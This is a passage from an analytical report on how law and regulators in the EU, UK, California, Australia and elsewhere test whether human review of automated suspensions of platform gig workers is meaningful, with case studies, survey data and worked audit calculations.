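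Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart challenged the ordinance in federal court. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, left the ordinance in place, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' announcement, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*.

### The new international convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2026). *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty covers self-employed workers too but binds only the countries that ratify it.

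It doesn't forbid software from suspending workers. Article 15 requires platforms to give workers, on request and without unreasonable delay, a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their access to work. Platforms must also offer a review, "as appropriate", of suspensions, deactivations and unpaid amounts, with "appropriate human involvement". Article 17 prohibits suspension on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

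How much this adds depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. De Stefano reads Article 15 as requiring a person who can assess the decision, consider the worker's explanation and reverse the outcome. He argues persuasively that a second automated check would not be a real review if it used the same data and logic as the first.

A government that wanted to do less could still point out that the text says neither "meaningful" nor "authority". De Stefano discloses that he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. He also explains that the spokespersons for employers and workers negotiated Articles 15 and 17 in private, so there is little record of what they meant by their wording. His reading is a good guide to what countries should write into their own laws, but some may not follow it.

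He also reads "unlawful" in Article 17 broadly, and thinks it can include arbitrary or groundless suspensions that breach the principle of good faith. If courts agree, workers could challenge the reason for a suspension, which data protection law seldom allows, as well as the procedure.

### Whether later review can protect a driver's income

The legal deadlines can also be measured by the earnings a suspended worker loses while waiting. Suppose a platform blocks Ferhat on Friday at 18:40, he asks for a review that evening, and the platform replies at the last moment the law allows.

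At his usual €640 a week, he would lose €1,280 if the platform took the full two weeks that the Platform Work Directive allows, about €2,960 if it took the month that the GDPR allows, and more than €8,000 if it extended that month to the full three. Both laws require the platform to act without undue delay, so a platform that always used these maximums would probably break the law.

Neither the Australian Code nor the ILO convention sets a deadline in days. The Code requires the platform to use reasonable endeavours to finish within a reasonable time. This flexibility makes sense when the platform is waiting for a police report, but much less when a reviewer could confirm a bridge closure in five minutes.

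Seattle allows the same two weeks as the EU, but in Seattle they normally come before the block. Ferhat would earn €1,280 while he argued his case, and if the company accepted the city's notice he would lose nothing. If he had been padding his fares, the platform would have to keep him on for another two weeks. That seems fair when small sums are at stake, but it would be unreasonable for a violent driver, so the exception for egregious misconduct is necessary.

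Paying workers during the suspension would help in the urgent cases. Employers often suspend an employee on full pay while they investigate an accusation, because the need to keep someone away from customers is not a reason to stop their wages. Neither the Platform Work Directive nor the Australian Code requires platforms to keep paying suspended workers.

A self-employed driver has no fixed wage to base suspension pay on, but the platform has his trip records and could pay him his average earnings for the same evenings over the previous two months. Payments could start on the second day, and the platform could recover the money if it confirmed the fraud. Some guilty drivers would disappear with a few days' pay, and the platform would have to treat that as a cost of blocking people before it knows what happened.

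A driver whose account reopens may also find that he has lost his place in a loyalty scheme or that the software offers him fewer trips. De Stefano warns that a lower ranking can do more damage than a short formal suspension, because it can last longer. The Australian Code deals with this well by requiring a platform that lifts a suspension to restore the same access and data as before, and a status or ranking no lower than the worker had. The EU's Directive says only that the platform must "rectify" the decision, which a court might or might not read the same way.

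Back pay is the most uncertain remedy, because compensation usually depends on a breach of the law and a mistaken suspension can be lawful. If the specialist overlooks the roadworks and blocks Ferhat for the weekend, Ferhat loses about €400. If the platform gave him written reasons the same night, it will say that it infringed none of his rights. He could reply that the platform used inaccurate map data or broke its contract with him, but few drivers would go to court over €400 with such an uncertain argument.

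The lack of automatic back pay also affects how platforms organise their reviews. Suppose one block in ten is a mistake and each mistake costs the driver €400, an average of €40 per block. A night-time check before each block that cost €15 and caught at least four mistakes in ten would save more than it cost. But the platform would pay for the check while the drivers got the benefit, so it has little financial reason to introduce one. A duty to repay lost earnings after every mistaken block, even if the block was lawful, would give it a reason. The platform could still block first in an emergency, but it would no longer save money by reviewing slowly.

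The table compares the written rules of the EU, Australia and the ILO on these points. The Australian entries follow the Code as the government first made it in 2024.

| Law | Human before the block? | Deadline for review | Power to restore access | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, for every restriction, suspension or termination | Written reply within two weeks of the request | Oversight staff must have authority to override automated decisions; the platform must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights | Yes, for infringements of the worker's rights |
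| GDPR, under the contract or consent exception | No | None in Article 22; one month under the general rule, extendable by two | Not stated in Article 22; the European guidelines require authority to change the decision | Yes, for damage from an infringement (Article 82) |
| Australia's Deactivation Code | No; before termination, a human must consider any response from the worker | A "reasonable time frame" | The platform must lift the suspension if it takes no further action, and restore the worker's previous access and ranking | None in the Code itself; workers have claimed lost pay before the Fair Work Commission |
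| ILO Convention No. 193 | No | "Without unreasonable delay" | Not stated; the review needs "appropriate human involvement" | "Appropriate remedies", which each country defines |

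## How regulators test whether human involvement is real

The Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide on every suspension but does not specify how carefully that person must examine the case. Regulators have begun to fill that gap. The AP has published guidance for organisations, the UK has a statutory definition that its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is now interpreting, and California has put a definition into its privacy regulations. All three require a reviewer with authority to change the decision, as the European guidelines do. They differ on when the reviewer must act, what they must examine, and what happens to a platform whose review fails the test.

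### The Dutch guidance

The AP consulted on a draft of its *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) in March 2025 and published the final version in July. The AP describes the document as a tool and "not a checklist", so ticking every question is not enough for a platform to pass, and missing one does not automatically mean it fails. The guidance's four parts cover people, technology and design, process, and governance.

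Under the part on people, a reviewer should be able to consider facts the software lacks, contact the person concerned if necessary, and understand roughly how the software reaches its results. In one of the AP's examples, which is close to platform work, a delivery company's algorithm uses the customer's rating to select complaints for investigation. Before the company decides, an employee judges whether each complaint is specific and serious enough, because a vague one may come from a customer who wants to harass the courier.

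On technology and design, the AP warns that a red risk score or the label "potential fraudster" can sway a reviewer before she reads anything else. It recommends a neutral display and a way to correct wrong data. It also suggests adding the files of randomly chosen people whom the software did not flag, so that the reviewer cannot assume every file contains a problem.

Timing, workload and authority all fall under process. On timing, the draft describes three arrangements in which a human acts before the final decision. A person may make the decision using information from an algorithm, a person may use the algorithm for only part of the question, or people may take part at several points. The AP considers involvement less meaningful if a person only checks a finished result, but accepts that a thorough analysis at that stage can still be enough. A specialist who examines a proposed block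 before it takes effect could therefore pass. Ferhat's reviewer, who opened his file on Monday, fits none of these arrangements.

The AP had already set a clearer condition for public bodies. In October 2024, it accepted that they may use algorithms to select people for checks without specific legislation (AP, 2024). According to the Dutch government's summary, the condition is that any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention. The advice does not apply to private platforms, but a platform that had a person review suspensions before they took effect would meet the same condition.

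The AP states that less time makes a review less meaningful, but it doesn't set a minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. It asks how long reviewers usually have, how many cases they handle a day and whether they must meet a quota. It also recommends going through the process with reviewers several times to estimate how long they take. Not setting a minimum is sensible, but it lets a platform claim that three minutes is enough, and a regulator who disagrees will have to find out how long a proper review takes.

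The AP goes further than the European formula on authority. It says a reviewer must be allowed to overrule the algorithm and must do so when necessary. In one example, a manager sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has told her how to correct the system. Another example comes from Polish employment offices, where staff rarely went against the algorithm. A handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check their corrections and they would have to explain themselves.

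The AP wants organisations to check reviewers' work without punishing them for mistakes. This is difficult, and the AP concedes that monitoring can itself discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the algorithm. In its governance chapter, it still recommends tracking how often reviewers reject the algorithm's result, and occasional "mystery shopping", in which the organisation inserts misleading data or results to see whether reviewers notice.

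### What the Dutch consultation changed

The final version kept the four themes. The clearest addition appears to be AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use such systems sensibly. Several respondents asked for it, according to the AP's summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), and Digital Policy Alert includes it in a short description of the final text, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Digital Policy Alert also describes the guidance as "mandating" clear interfaces, which is too strong because the AP offers the document as practical help.

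Several respondents asked the AP to explain what counts as a "decision" and when it "significantly affects" someone. The AP left both questions out of the final guidance and promised further work on key concepts, as it explained in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The answers determine whether a short block by a platform falls under Article 22. The AP published draft guidelines on the right to an explanation on 21 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026).

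Some respondents also argued that reviewers should never receive a finished decision from an algorithm, because a human should be involved earlier. This would rule out the most common arrangement on platforms, in which software proposes a block and a person confirms it. In its draft, the AP treats that arrangement as weaker but acceptable.

The AP has put similar questions to the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst. In an August 2025 letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it urged the authority to plan a review of its automated selection tools. According to the Belastingdienst, one of the AP's concerns was that human involvement after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the authority could not yet show that it was. The AP thus treated missing evidence as a problem in itself, much as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with Uber.

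### The UK's definition and the ICO's draft

The UK kept the GDPR as national law after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The word "taking" supports the argument for prior review. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel section for law enforcement, contains the same requirement.

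The Act also made it less important whether human involvement is real, because since 5 February 2026 UK law has permitted most solely automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, as Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026) explains. The earlier prohibition still applies to sensitive data. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British platform may therefore let software block a driver over suspected detours if it has a lawful basis for using his data, informs him, hears his side and offers a human review. It has less freedom to block him automatically over a failed selfie check that uses biometric data to identify him, because such data is sensitive.

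In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), the regulator sets out what a person should do for her involvement to count:

- review the decision at a point where she can affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
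- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should meet these criteria every time, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should record how she was involved, and designing the system does not count as involvement in its later decisions. Under the draft, her involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while she can still change the recommendation. The draft makes the case for prior review more clearly than anything the AP has published about Uber.

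In a less helpful example from the ICO's draft, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO presents this as meaningful involvement, but nothing in the example indicates that the manager asked why the employee was late.

The ICO also excludes simple rules that a human has set in advance, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, because the system applying them makes no decision of its own. Blocking a driver whose licence has expired might fall under this exclusion. Blocking a driver for low ratings should not, even if the platform argues that a manager chose the minimum score. An average of passengers' ratings is an evaluation of the driver, and the ICO treats an automated evaluation of a prospective tenant, based partly on landlords' ratings, as a decision. The ICO could usefully state this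 in its final guidance.

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objected to the draft's scope, fearing a "massive loophole" when a person acts solely on the system's conclusion. The ICO has closed much of this loophole on paper, because someone who merely passes on a result does not meet the criteria, but it stays open in practice until somebody checks what that person did.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) separates human *involvement*, which comes before the decision, from human *intervention*, which a person can request afterwards. The later reviewer needs similar authority and training, and must also consider any new evidence the person provides. If reviewers often change decisions at this stage, the ICO advises the organisation to look for a fault in the system.

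The guidance is still a draft, according to the front page of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the ICO had indicated that the final text would follow in the summer, as Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reports. A statutory code will also follow, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027. It will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

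### California's definition and its human appeal

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations define automated decision-making technology as technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, the human decision-maker must:

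- "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision";
- review and analyse that output, together with "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision";
- have "authority to make or change the decision based on their analysis".

The rules apply to significant decisions, including suspending or terminating someone's work, and cover independent contractors as well as employees. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the agency dropped that category. Whether the rules apply to a platform whose staff confirm the software's proposals now depends on the definition of human involvement.

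If the rules do apply, the platform must tell workers about the technology beforehand, give them information about its use on request, and let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. That reviewer must understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and consider what the worker submits.

Most platforms will probably prefer to offer the appeal, since an opt-out would require them to maintain a second procedure for suspending people. Software may therefore suspend a California driver's account before a human reviews the case. As in Europe, the appeal does not make the original decision a human one. It also replaces the right to opt out, which many drivers might have valued more.

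The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. Nobody yet knows how strictly the agency will read "review and analyse".

### The three tests compared

| | AP guidance | UK statute and ICO draft | California regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must the person act? | Before the final decision | Before the decision is applied | While making the decision; no separate rule on timing |
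| What authority does she need? | Permission to overrule the algorithm, and freedom to use it | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision based on her analysis |
| What must she consider? | All relevant factors, including facts the algorithm lacks | Relevant data and factors on which the decision was based | The output and any other relevant information |
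| What must she understand? | How the algorithm reaches its results and when it may be wrong | Its logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output |
| How much time must she have? | Enough for the decision in question | Not specified | Not specified |
| What records are needed? | A documented policy; monitoring recommended | How the person was involved | None in the definition |
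| What if the review fails the test? | Article 22's prohibition applies unless there is an exception | Safeguards apply, with a prohibition for most sensitive data | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal |

The row on what the reviewer must consider could decide Ferhat's case. The software never used the city's notice about the bridge, so it was not among the data "on which the decision was based". A reviewer who ignored the notice before a block could therefore claim to have met the literal wording of that ICO criterion. The ICO requires someone reviewing a decision after a block to consider new evidence, and the final guidance should extend this requirement to reviews before a block. The AP and California already expect the reviewer at that earlier stage to look beyond the software's data.

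Of the three, only the AP asks how much time reviewers have. This may be its most useful contribution, because a platform can meet the criteria in every other row with a well-written job description and still give its staff no time to read the files.

### The Italian inspections of Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice investigated Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo. Inspectors first examined how Foodinho's software scored riders and distributed work among them in July 2019, when about 19,000 riders were delivering for the company. Riders with high scores could choose their shifts first, so a low score could leave a rider with few hours even though his account remained open.

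In its decision of 10 June 2021, the Garante treated this loss of work as a significant effect of an automated decision. It also found that Foodinho had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention, give their view or contest the result, in breach of Article 22(3). The Garante fined the company €2.6 million and ordered it to introduce these safeguards, check the accuracy of its algorithms' results and prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings. Foodinho had 60 days to begin and a further 90 to finish the changes to its algorithms.

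The case was comparatively easy to prove because the company had not set up the review, so the inspectors did not have to judge whether a reviewer had thought hard enough. Even so, almost two years passed between the inspection and the decision.

The second investigation followed the death of Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider who had a road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Shortly afterwards, Glovo sent him a message saying it had deactivated his account for failing to comply with its terms. The company said the message was an error. It seems very unlikely that anyone with the authority to stop the message had looked at his file.

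In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. The regulator again found that the company had not done enough to guarantee human intervention and a way to contest automated decisions. It also ordered Foodinho to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks or deactivates an account, and banned it from using facial recognition to verify riders' identities.

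The order about messages matters as well as the fine, because a rider who receives a standard sentence about terms and conditions cannot tell what he is accused of or whom to ask. Changing the messages costs the company little and makes its human review easier to use, but it does not ensure that the person who answers will examine the case.

### Evidence that a regulator can collect

Companies' own descriptions of their review are weak evidence. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a survey of British organisations using AI in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The survey covers all kinds of AI, many of them harmless, so it cannot show how firms handle serious decisions.

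The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as supporting human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement, Inside Privacy reports. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator's conclusion that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". The employers took part voluntarily and may not be typical. Some may have believed that a person was deciding.

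A regulator investigating a platform would do better to ask for records that the reviewers' daily work produces:

- **Time stamps.** The regulator needs the times at which the software raised the flag, the block took effect, and somebody opened and closed the file. The system should generate them, because an employee can type any time she likes into a note.
- **Permissions in the software.** A reviewer's login either lets her reject a block and reopen an account or it does not. The access log also reveals which documents she opened. If she never opened the driver's photograph of the closed bridge, she cannot have considered it.
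- **Case notes.** Identical reasons in hundreds of files suggest routine approval. Varied reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be, since a language model can write a different paragraph for every driver. The regulator should compare the note with the documents the reviewer opened.
- **Minutes per case.** An average can hide a great deal. If 3,000 expired licences take 30 seconds each, a team that averages three minutes over 4,000 files has more than ten minutes for each of the rest. The regulator needs the figures for each type of flag.
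- **Override rates.** These are most informative when split by reviewer, type of flag and time of day. A rate that falls to zero on Friday nights may mean that nobody is reading the files then.
- **Sampled re-decisions.** Independent assessors decide a random sample again without seeing the first outcome. This is the most expensive evidence to collect, and the only item on this list that measures how many mistakes the reviewers missed.

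Respondents to the Dutch consultation also suggested giving reviewers a field to record when they disagree with the algorithm. If a reviewer often disagrees but confirms the block anyway, the problem probably lies in her authority or instructions, and more training in spotting mistakes would not solve it.

The AP's mystery shopping can supplement these methods. A platform could insert 50 artificial files with a clear innocent explanation and count how often reviewers reject the suspension. The files must not get a real driver suspended. They should also be about as difficult as real ones, because reviewers who catch 45 easy planted errors may still miss most of the difficult mistakes in their ordinary work.

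### Why a low override rate proves nothing alone

A regulator may suspect reviewers of approving everything if they reverse only four suspensions in a thousand, but frequent agreement can have an innocent cause. The Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's early advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation.

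Let *e* be the share of the software's proposals that are wrong, *d* the share of those mistakes that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct proposals that they reverse by mistake. The override rate *r* is then

*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Two very different teams of reviewers can have the same override rate of 0.4%. In one, the software is wrong in 0.4% of cases and the reviewers catch every mistake without adding any of their own. In the other, the software is wrong in 8% of cases and the reviewers catch only one mistake in 20 (0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004).

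A high reversal rate is just as ambiguous. If reviewers reverse 30% of proposed suspensions, they may be carefully correcting very inaccurate software, or they may be letting fraudsters through. The regulator therefore needs the independent sample to estimate *e* without relying on the reviewers.

### An invented audit file

A hypothetical platform employs six reviewers for 35 hours a week each. In one week its software proposes 4,000 suspensions, and each account stays open unless a reviewer confirms the proposal. The reviewers have completed a training course, and each can reject a proposal without asking anyone. The platform tells the regulator that trained staff with full authority assess every case before any driver loses access.

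The six work 210 hours, or 12,600 minutes, which leaves 3.15 minutes per file. That assumes they never take a break, attend a meeting or help a colleague. If those activities take up a fifth of their time, the figure falls to about two and a half minutes.

The reviewers reject 16 of the 4,000 suspensions the software proposes in a week, or 0.4%. The regulator then gives a random sample of 400 of the proposals to independent assessors, who do not know what the software or the reviewers concluded. The assessors find that 32 of the 400 suspensions, or 8%, would be wrong. At that rate, about 320 of the week's proposals were wrong. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, the reviewers caught only 5% of the errors (16 ÷ 320), and about 304 drivers lost their accounts by mistake.

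With a sample of 400, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 11%. Even at 6%, the reviewers would have caught at most about 7% of the mistakes, so the platform can't blame the result on the small sample. It would have a better objection if it argued that the assessors used a more lenient definition of fraud. The regulator can test that by having two assessors decide each case separately and checking how often they agree.

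The file also shows that 900 of the flagged drivers had used the app before the review to explain an unusual trip. According to the access log, the reviewers opened 90 of those explanations.

Under the AP's guidance, the platform does well on timing and formal authority but badly on workload, considering all relevant factors, and overruling the software when necessary, which reviewers failed to do about 304 times. The guidance is not a checklist, so the AP would have to weigh these points together, but it would have good grounds to call the suspensions solely automated. The platform would then need an exception under Article 22(2), and it would struggle to argue that automation was necessary for the contract when its own procedure was supposed to include a human.

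The platform has a stronger case under the ICO's draft. Someone with training and authority looked at every file before the decision took effect, and the draft sets no minimum review time. The platform could even argue that the drivers' explanations were not data on which the software had based its proposals. But the ICO wants involvement that is active and has an actual impact on the outcome, and reviewers who missed at least 19 errors in 20 had very little impact. The regulator should probably still find no meaningful involvement. Even then, the platform could continue to suspend drivers automatically in most cases if it offered them the required safeguards.

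In California, the 810 unopened explanations would be the platform's main difficulty, because a reviewer must analyse other relevant information as well as the output. The platform has a stronger case for the 3,100 drivers who sent no explanation. Its reviewers knew how to read the flag, looked at it and could have rejected it, and the definition does not depend on how often they were right. The team's work that week might therefore count as human involvement for most drivers, but not for those whose explanations were left unopened.

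To fix the problem, the platform first has to find out how long a proper review takes. If it takes 12 minutes, 4,000 files require 800 hours a week, or about 23 reviewers instead of six. The platform could also keep its six reviewers and raise the threshold until the software proposes no more than 1,050 suspensions a week. Either way, it would then need a second independent sample, because reviewers with four times as long to read a file may still agree with the software.

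## Whether human review corrects wrongful suspensions

If independent reviewers decided real suspensions again, as in the invented audit file, the results would show how many mistakes the original reviewers miss. Platforms seldom publish even simpler figures. The American Prospect (2024) reported that neither Uber nor its American rival Lyft shared recent deactivation figures when journalists asked. The evidence on outcomes therefore comes from surveys of workers, the records of driver centres and a handful of company statements. None of it uses a random sample of suspended workers, and the reported share of workers reinstated ranges from almost all to almost none.

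### What deactivated workers report

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023. Forty had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform had eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate.

The figure may be right, but it rests on fewer than 20 people. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' association, recruited the respondents by paying a local worker in each of three cities to publicise the survey, and people with a grievance had more reason than others to answer its 48 questions. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Human Rights Watch itself warns that the results don't generalise.

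The survey could also understate the problem, because it relies on platforms to admit their mistakes. If a platform wrongly blocks a worker and then wrongly rejects her appeal, she does not count as cleared.

Some mistakes never reach an appeal. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, told a worker whom Human Rights Watch calls Sandra C. that more than 10% of her deliveries were late. Her screenshots showed one late delivery in over 60. Appealing seemed harder than taking the online course Shipt demanded, so she took the course. Shipt then deactivated her account for not completing it, and she had to take it twice more before her account reopened six days later.

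Surveys by campaigning groups are larger but have similar weaknesses. The Asian Law Caucus' *Unchecked Discrimination and Secret Algorithms Fuel Deactivation Crisis Among CA Rideshare Drivers* (2023) covers 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California, 67% of whom had lost access in some form, according to Bienasz. All 727 drivers in the Action Center on Race and the Economy's *Driven Out By AI* had lost an account in the previous five years, so that survey cannot show how common deactivation is. Futurism reports that 85% of respondents had no warning and 15% received no reason.

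By contrast, Uber told Khafagy (2025) that fewer than 2% of its New York City drivers were permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025 (*New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*). Both figures could be accurate, because the Californian one counts any loss of access a driver could remember, while Uber's counts only permanent deactivations over six months. Uber's figure therefore leaves out temporary blocks, which were a large part of the Dutch case.

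### Reinstatement rates in Seattle, New York and Chicago

The most useful data come from Seattle, where an earlier ordinance, from 2021, let ride-hailing drivers challenge a deactivation with a representative's help. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington study, analysed about 1,400 cases that the city's resolution centre handled between July 2021 and January 2023, and drew on a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. About 80% of the drivers the centre helped got their accounts back, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). The median suspension for those drivers was 111 days. Someone earning Ferhat's €640 a week would lose about €10,100 in that time.

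Lyft called the method flawed because the study left out drivers who had requested a review in other ways. This is a fair objection to the 111-day figure, and the typical suspension was probably much shorter. Drivers whom Lyft reinstated after one phone call did not need the centre, and the centre opened with a backlog of drivers who had already been waiting.

The 80% reinstatement rate may also include suspensions that were justified. Over half the cases concerned what the researchers called minor issues, such as an expired licence or a scanned copy in place of an original document. A driver who renews an expired licence gets his account back, even though the platform was right to block it.

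The centre's operator, the Teamsters-linked Drivers Union, reported a lower figure for the centre's first six months. It represented 479 drivers and regained 140 accounts, or 29%, according to its *2021 Annual Narrative Report*. Many cases were probably still open at the end of the year, so the later study is a better guide to the outcomes.

One of the union's cases shows how an internal review can fail. A couple bought a new car for $50,000 to drive for a platform. The mechanic who inspected it wrote the year as 2021 instead of 2022, and the platform closed the account for fraudulent documents. The couple appealed through the platform, uploading a corrected form and explaining the error. The company replied that "after careful review" it maintained its position and that its decision was final. When a union representative sent in the evidence, the company reopened the account and apologised.

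The couple had already sent the correction that should have settled the matter, but whoever handled the internal appeal apparently missed it or could not act on it. Drivers Union picked this case to show the value of its work, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

Two drivers' organisations in New York give reinstatement figures that seem irreconcilable. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights group, analysed nearly 350 surveys that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance had collected from deactivated drivers. Of the 154 who had appealed to Uber directly or through its review panel, 95% were still deactivated. The Independent Drivers Guild, which runs that panel with Uber, answered that it had won reinstatement for more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened.

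The two claims are compatible. If the 4,000 cases the Guild won are 90% of its total, it opened about 4,440 and lost about 440. The survey's 146 unsuccessful drivers could all be among those 440, and drivers who are back at work have little reason to fill in a survey about deactivation. The Guild's figure also has problems. Uber partly funds the Guild, and drivers accused of theft or assault cannot use the panel. Uber told Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* that it could not confirm the 4,000, which might include old cases.

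Rules about who may appeal affect these rates as much as the quality of the review does. The statewide appeals process that replaced Seattle's excludes allegations of assault, harassment and deliberate fraud, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. These rules would have excluded Ferhat's case. A centre that handles cases about expired documents but not accusations of fraud should have a high success rate.

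In Chicago, by contrast, only 3.7% of ride-hailing drivers regained their chauffeur licence over five years, NBC Chicago reports, citing city records obtained by a journalism centre at DePaul University. The figure covers city licences, not platform accounts, and does not show how many drivers asked for a hearing. Drivers say the platforms bypass the hearing by deactivating them first. The low rate might mean that most deactivations were justified, or that hardly anyone found a way to contest them.

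Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026) promises that a real person evaluates every appeal, but it doesn't say how many appeals were filed, how many succeeded or how many days people waited. Uber must have these figures, and publishing them by reason for deactivation would let outsiders begin to judge whether the reviews correct wrongful deactivations.

### The suspensions that nobody contests

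Even a very good appeal process corrects few mistakes if most wrongly suspended workers don't use it. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 1,000 workers. If 30% of them complain and 80% of their complaints succeed, the platform corrects 240 suspensions and leaves 760 in place. If the complaints first go to agents who cannot restore access and who forward only half of them, and 80% of the forwarded complaints succeed, the platform corrects only 120.

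Reinstatement also does not recover the income workers lose while they wait. At €120 a day, a five-day wait leaves each reinstated worker €600 short, or €144,000 in total for 240 workers.

In the better of these versions, the success rate is 80%, the same as in Seattle, yet 76% of the wrongful suspensions remain in force. The success rate can also be low with the same reviewers. If 900 workers who did break the rules also complain, and the reviewers correctly reject them all, the rate falls to 20% (240 of 1,200 complaints), although the same workers get their accounts back.

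We lack a figure for the share of wrongly suspended workers who complain. A survey commissioned by the AP gives some idea of it, though for the Dutch public rather than for drivers. The research firm Invior questioned 1,480 members of a citizens' panel in April 2025, and the AP published the results a year later. According to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026), 37% did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

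Real awareness may be even lower. Only 15% of the people invited completed the questionnaire, and they may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Invior also listed a made-up right, the right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% thought it was real, so some of those who recognised the real right were probably guessing.

In the same survey, 19% of respondents reported receiving an adverse decision from an organisation that could not explain it. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation and 39% did not complain to anyone. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know they could, 27% did not know where or how, and 18% saw no point.

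The decisions ranged from rejected job applications to blocked accounts, and some may not have been automated. A driver who has lost his income has a stronger reason to complain than someone who never heard back about a job. But he may also know the language less well or doubt that anyone will read what he writes. In Texas, over a third of the deactivated workers in the Human Rights Watch survey could not work out how to appeal. At the Dutch rate of 44%, the invented platform would correct 352 errors and leave 648 uncorrected.

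The table shows what different improvements would do for the original 10,000 suspensions.

| Change | Wrongful suspensions | Corrected after a complaint | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 240 | 760 |
| Reviewers uphold every justified complaint | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 60% of wrongly suspended workers complain | 1,000 | 480 | 520 |
| Software makes half as many mistakes | 500 | 120 | 380 |

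Eliminating reviewers' mistakes would help only 60 more workers, while telling workers plainly, in a language they read, that they can appeal and giving them an appeal button that works when their account is blocked could help 240 more.

Under prior review, a person checks every proposed suspension before it takes effect, whether or not the worker would have complained. The reviewer has to catch only 24% of the mistakes to match the complaints desk's 240, and the workers whose suspensions are stopped lose nothing. The team in the invented audit caught about 5%, which here would be 50. Whether prior review does better than a complaints desk therefore depends on how good people are at spotting a machine's errors.

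### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

The closest experiments come largely from medicine, where a professional looks at a case with the software's suggestion already on the screen. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

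The radiologists had the authority to disagree with the software and could see the image themselves. Experience helped, but even the best group misread more than half of the cases that the software got wrong. A platform's reviewer usually has less training than a radiologist, but she can ask the driver what happened, and a notice about a closed bridge is easier to interpret than a mammogram.

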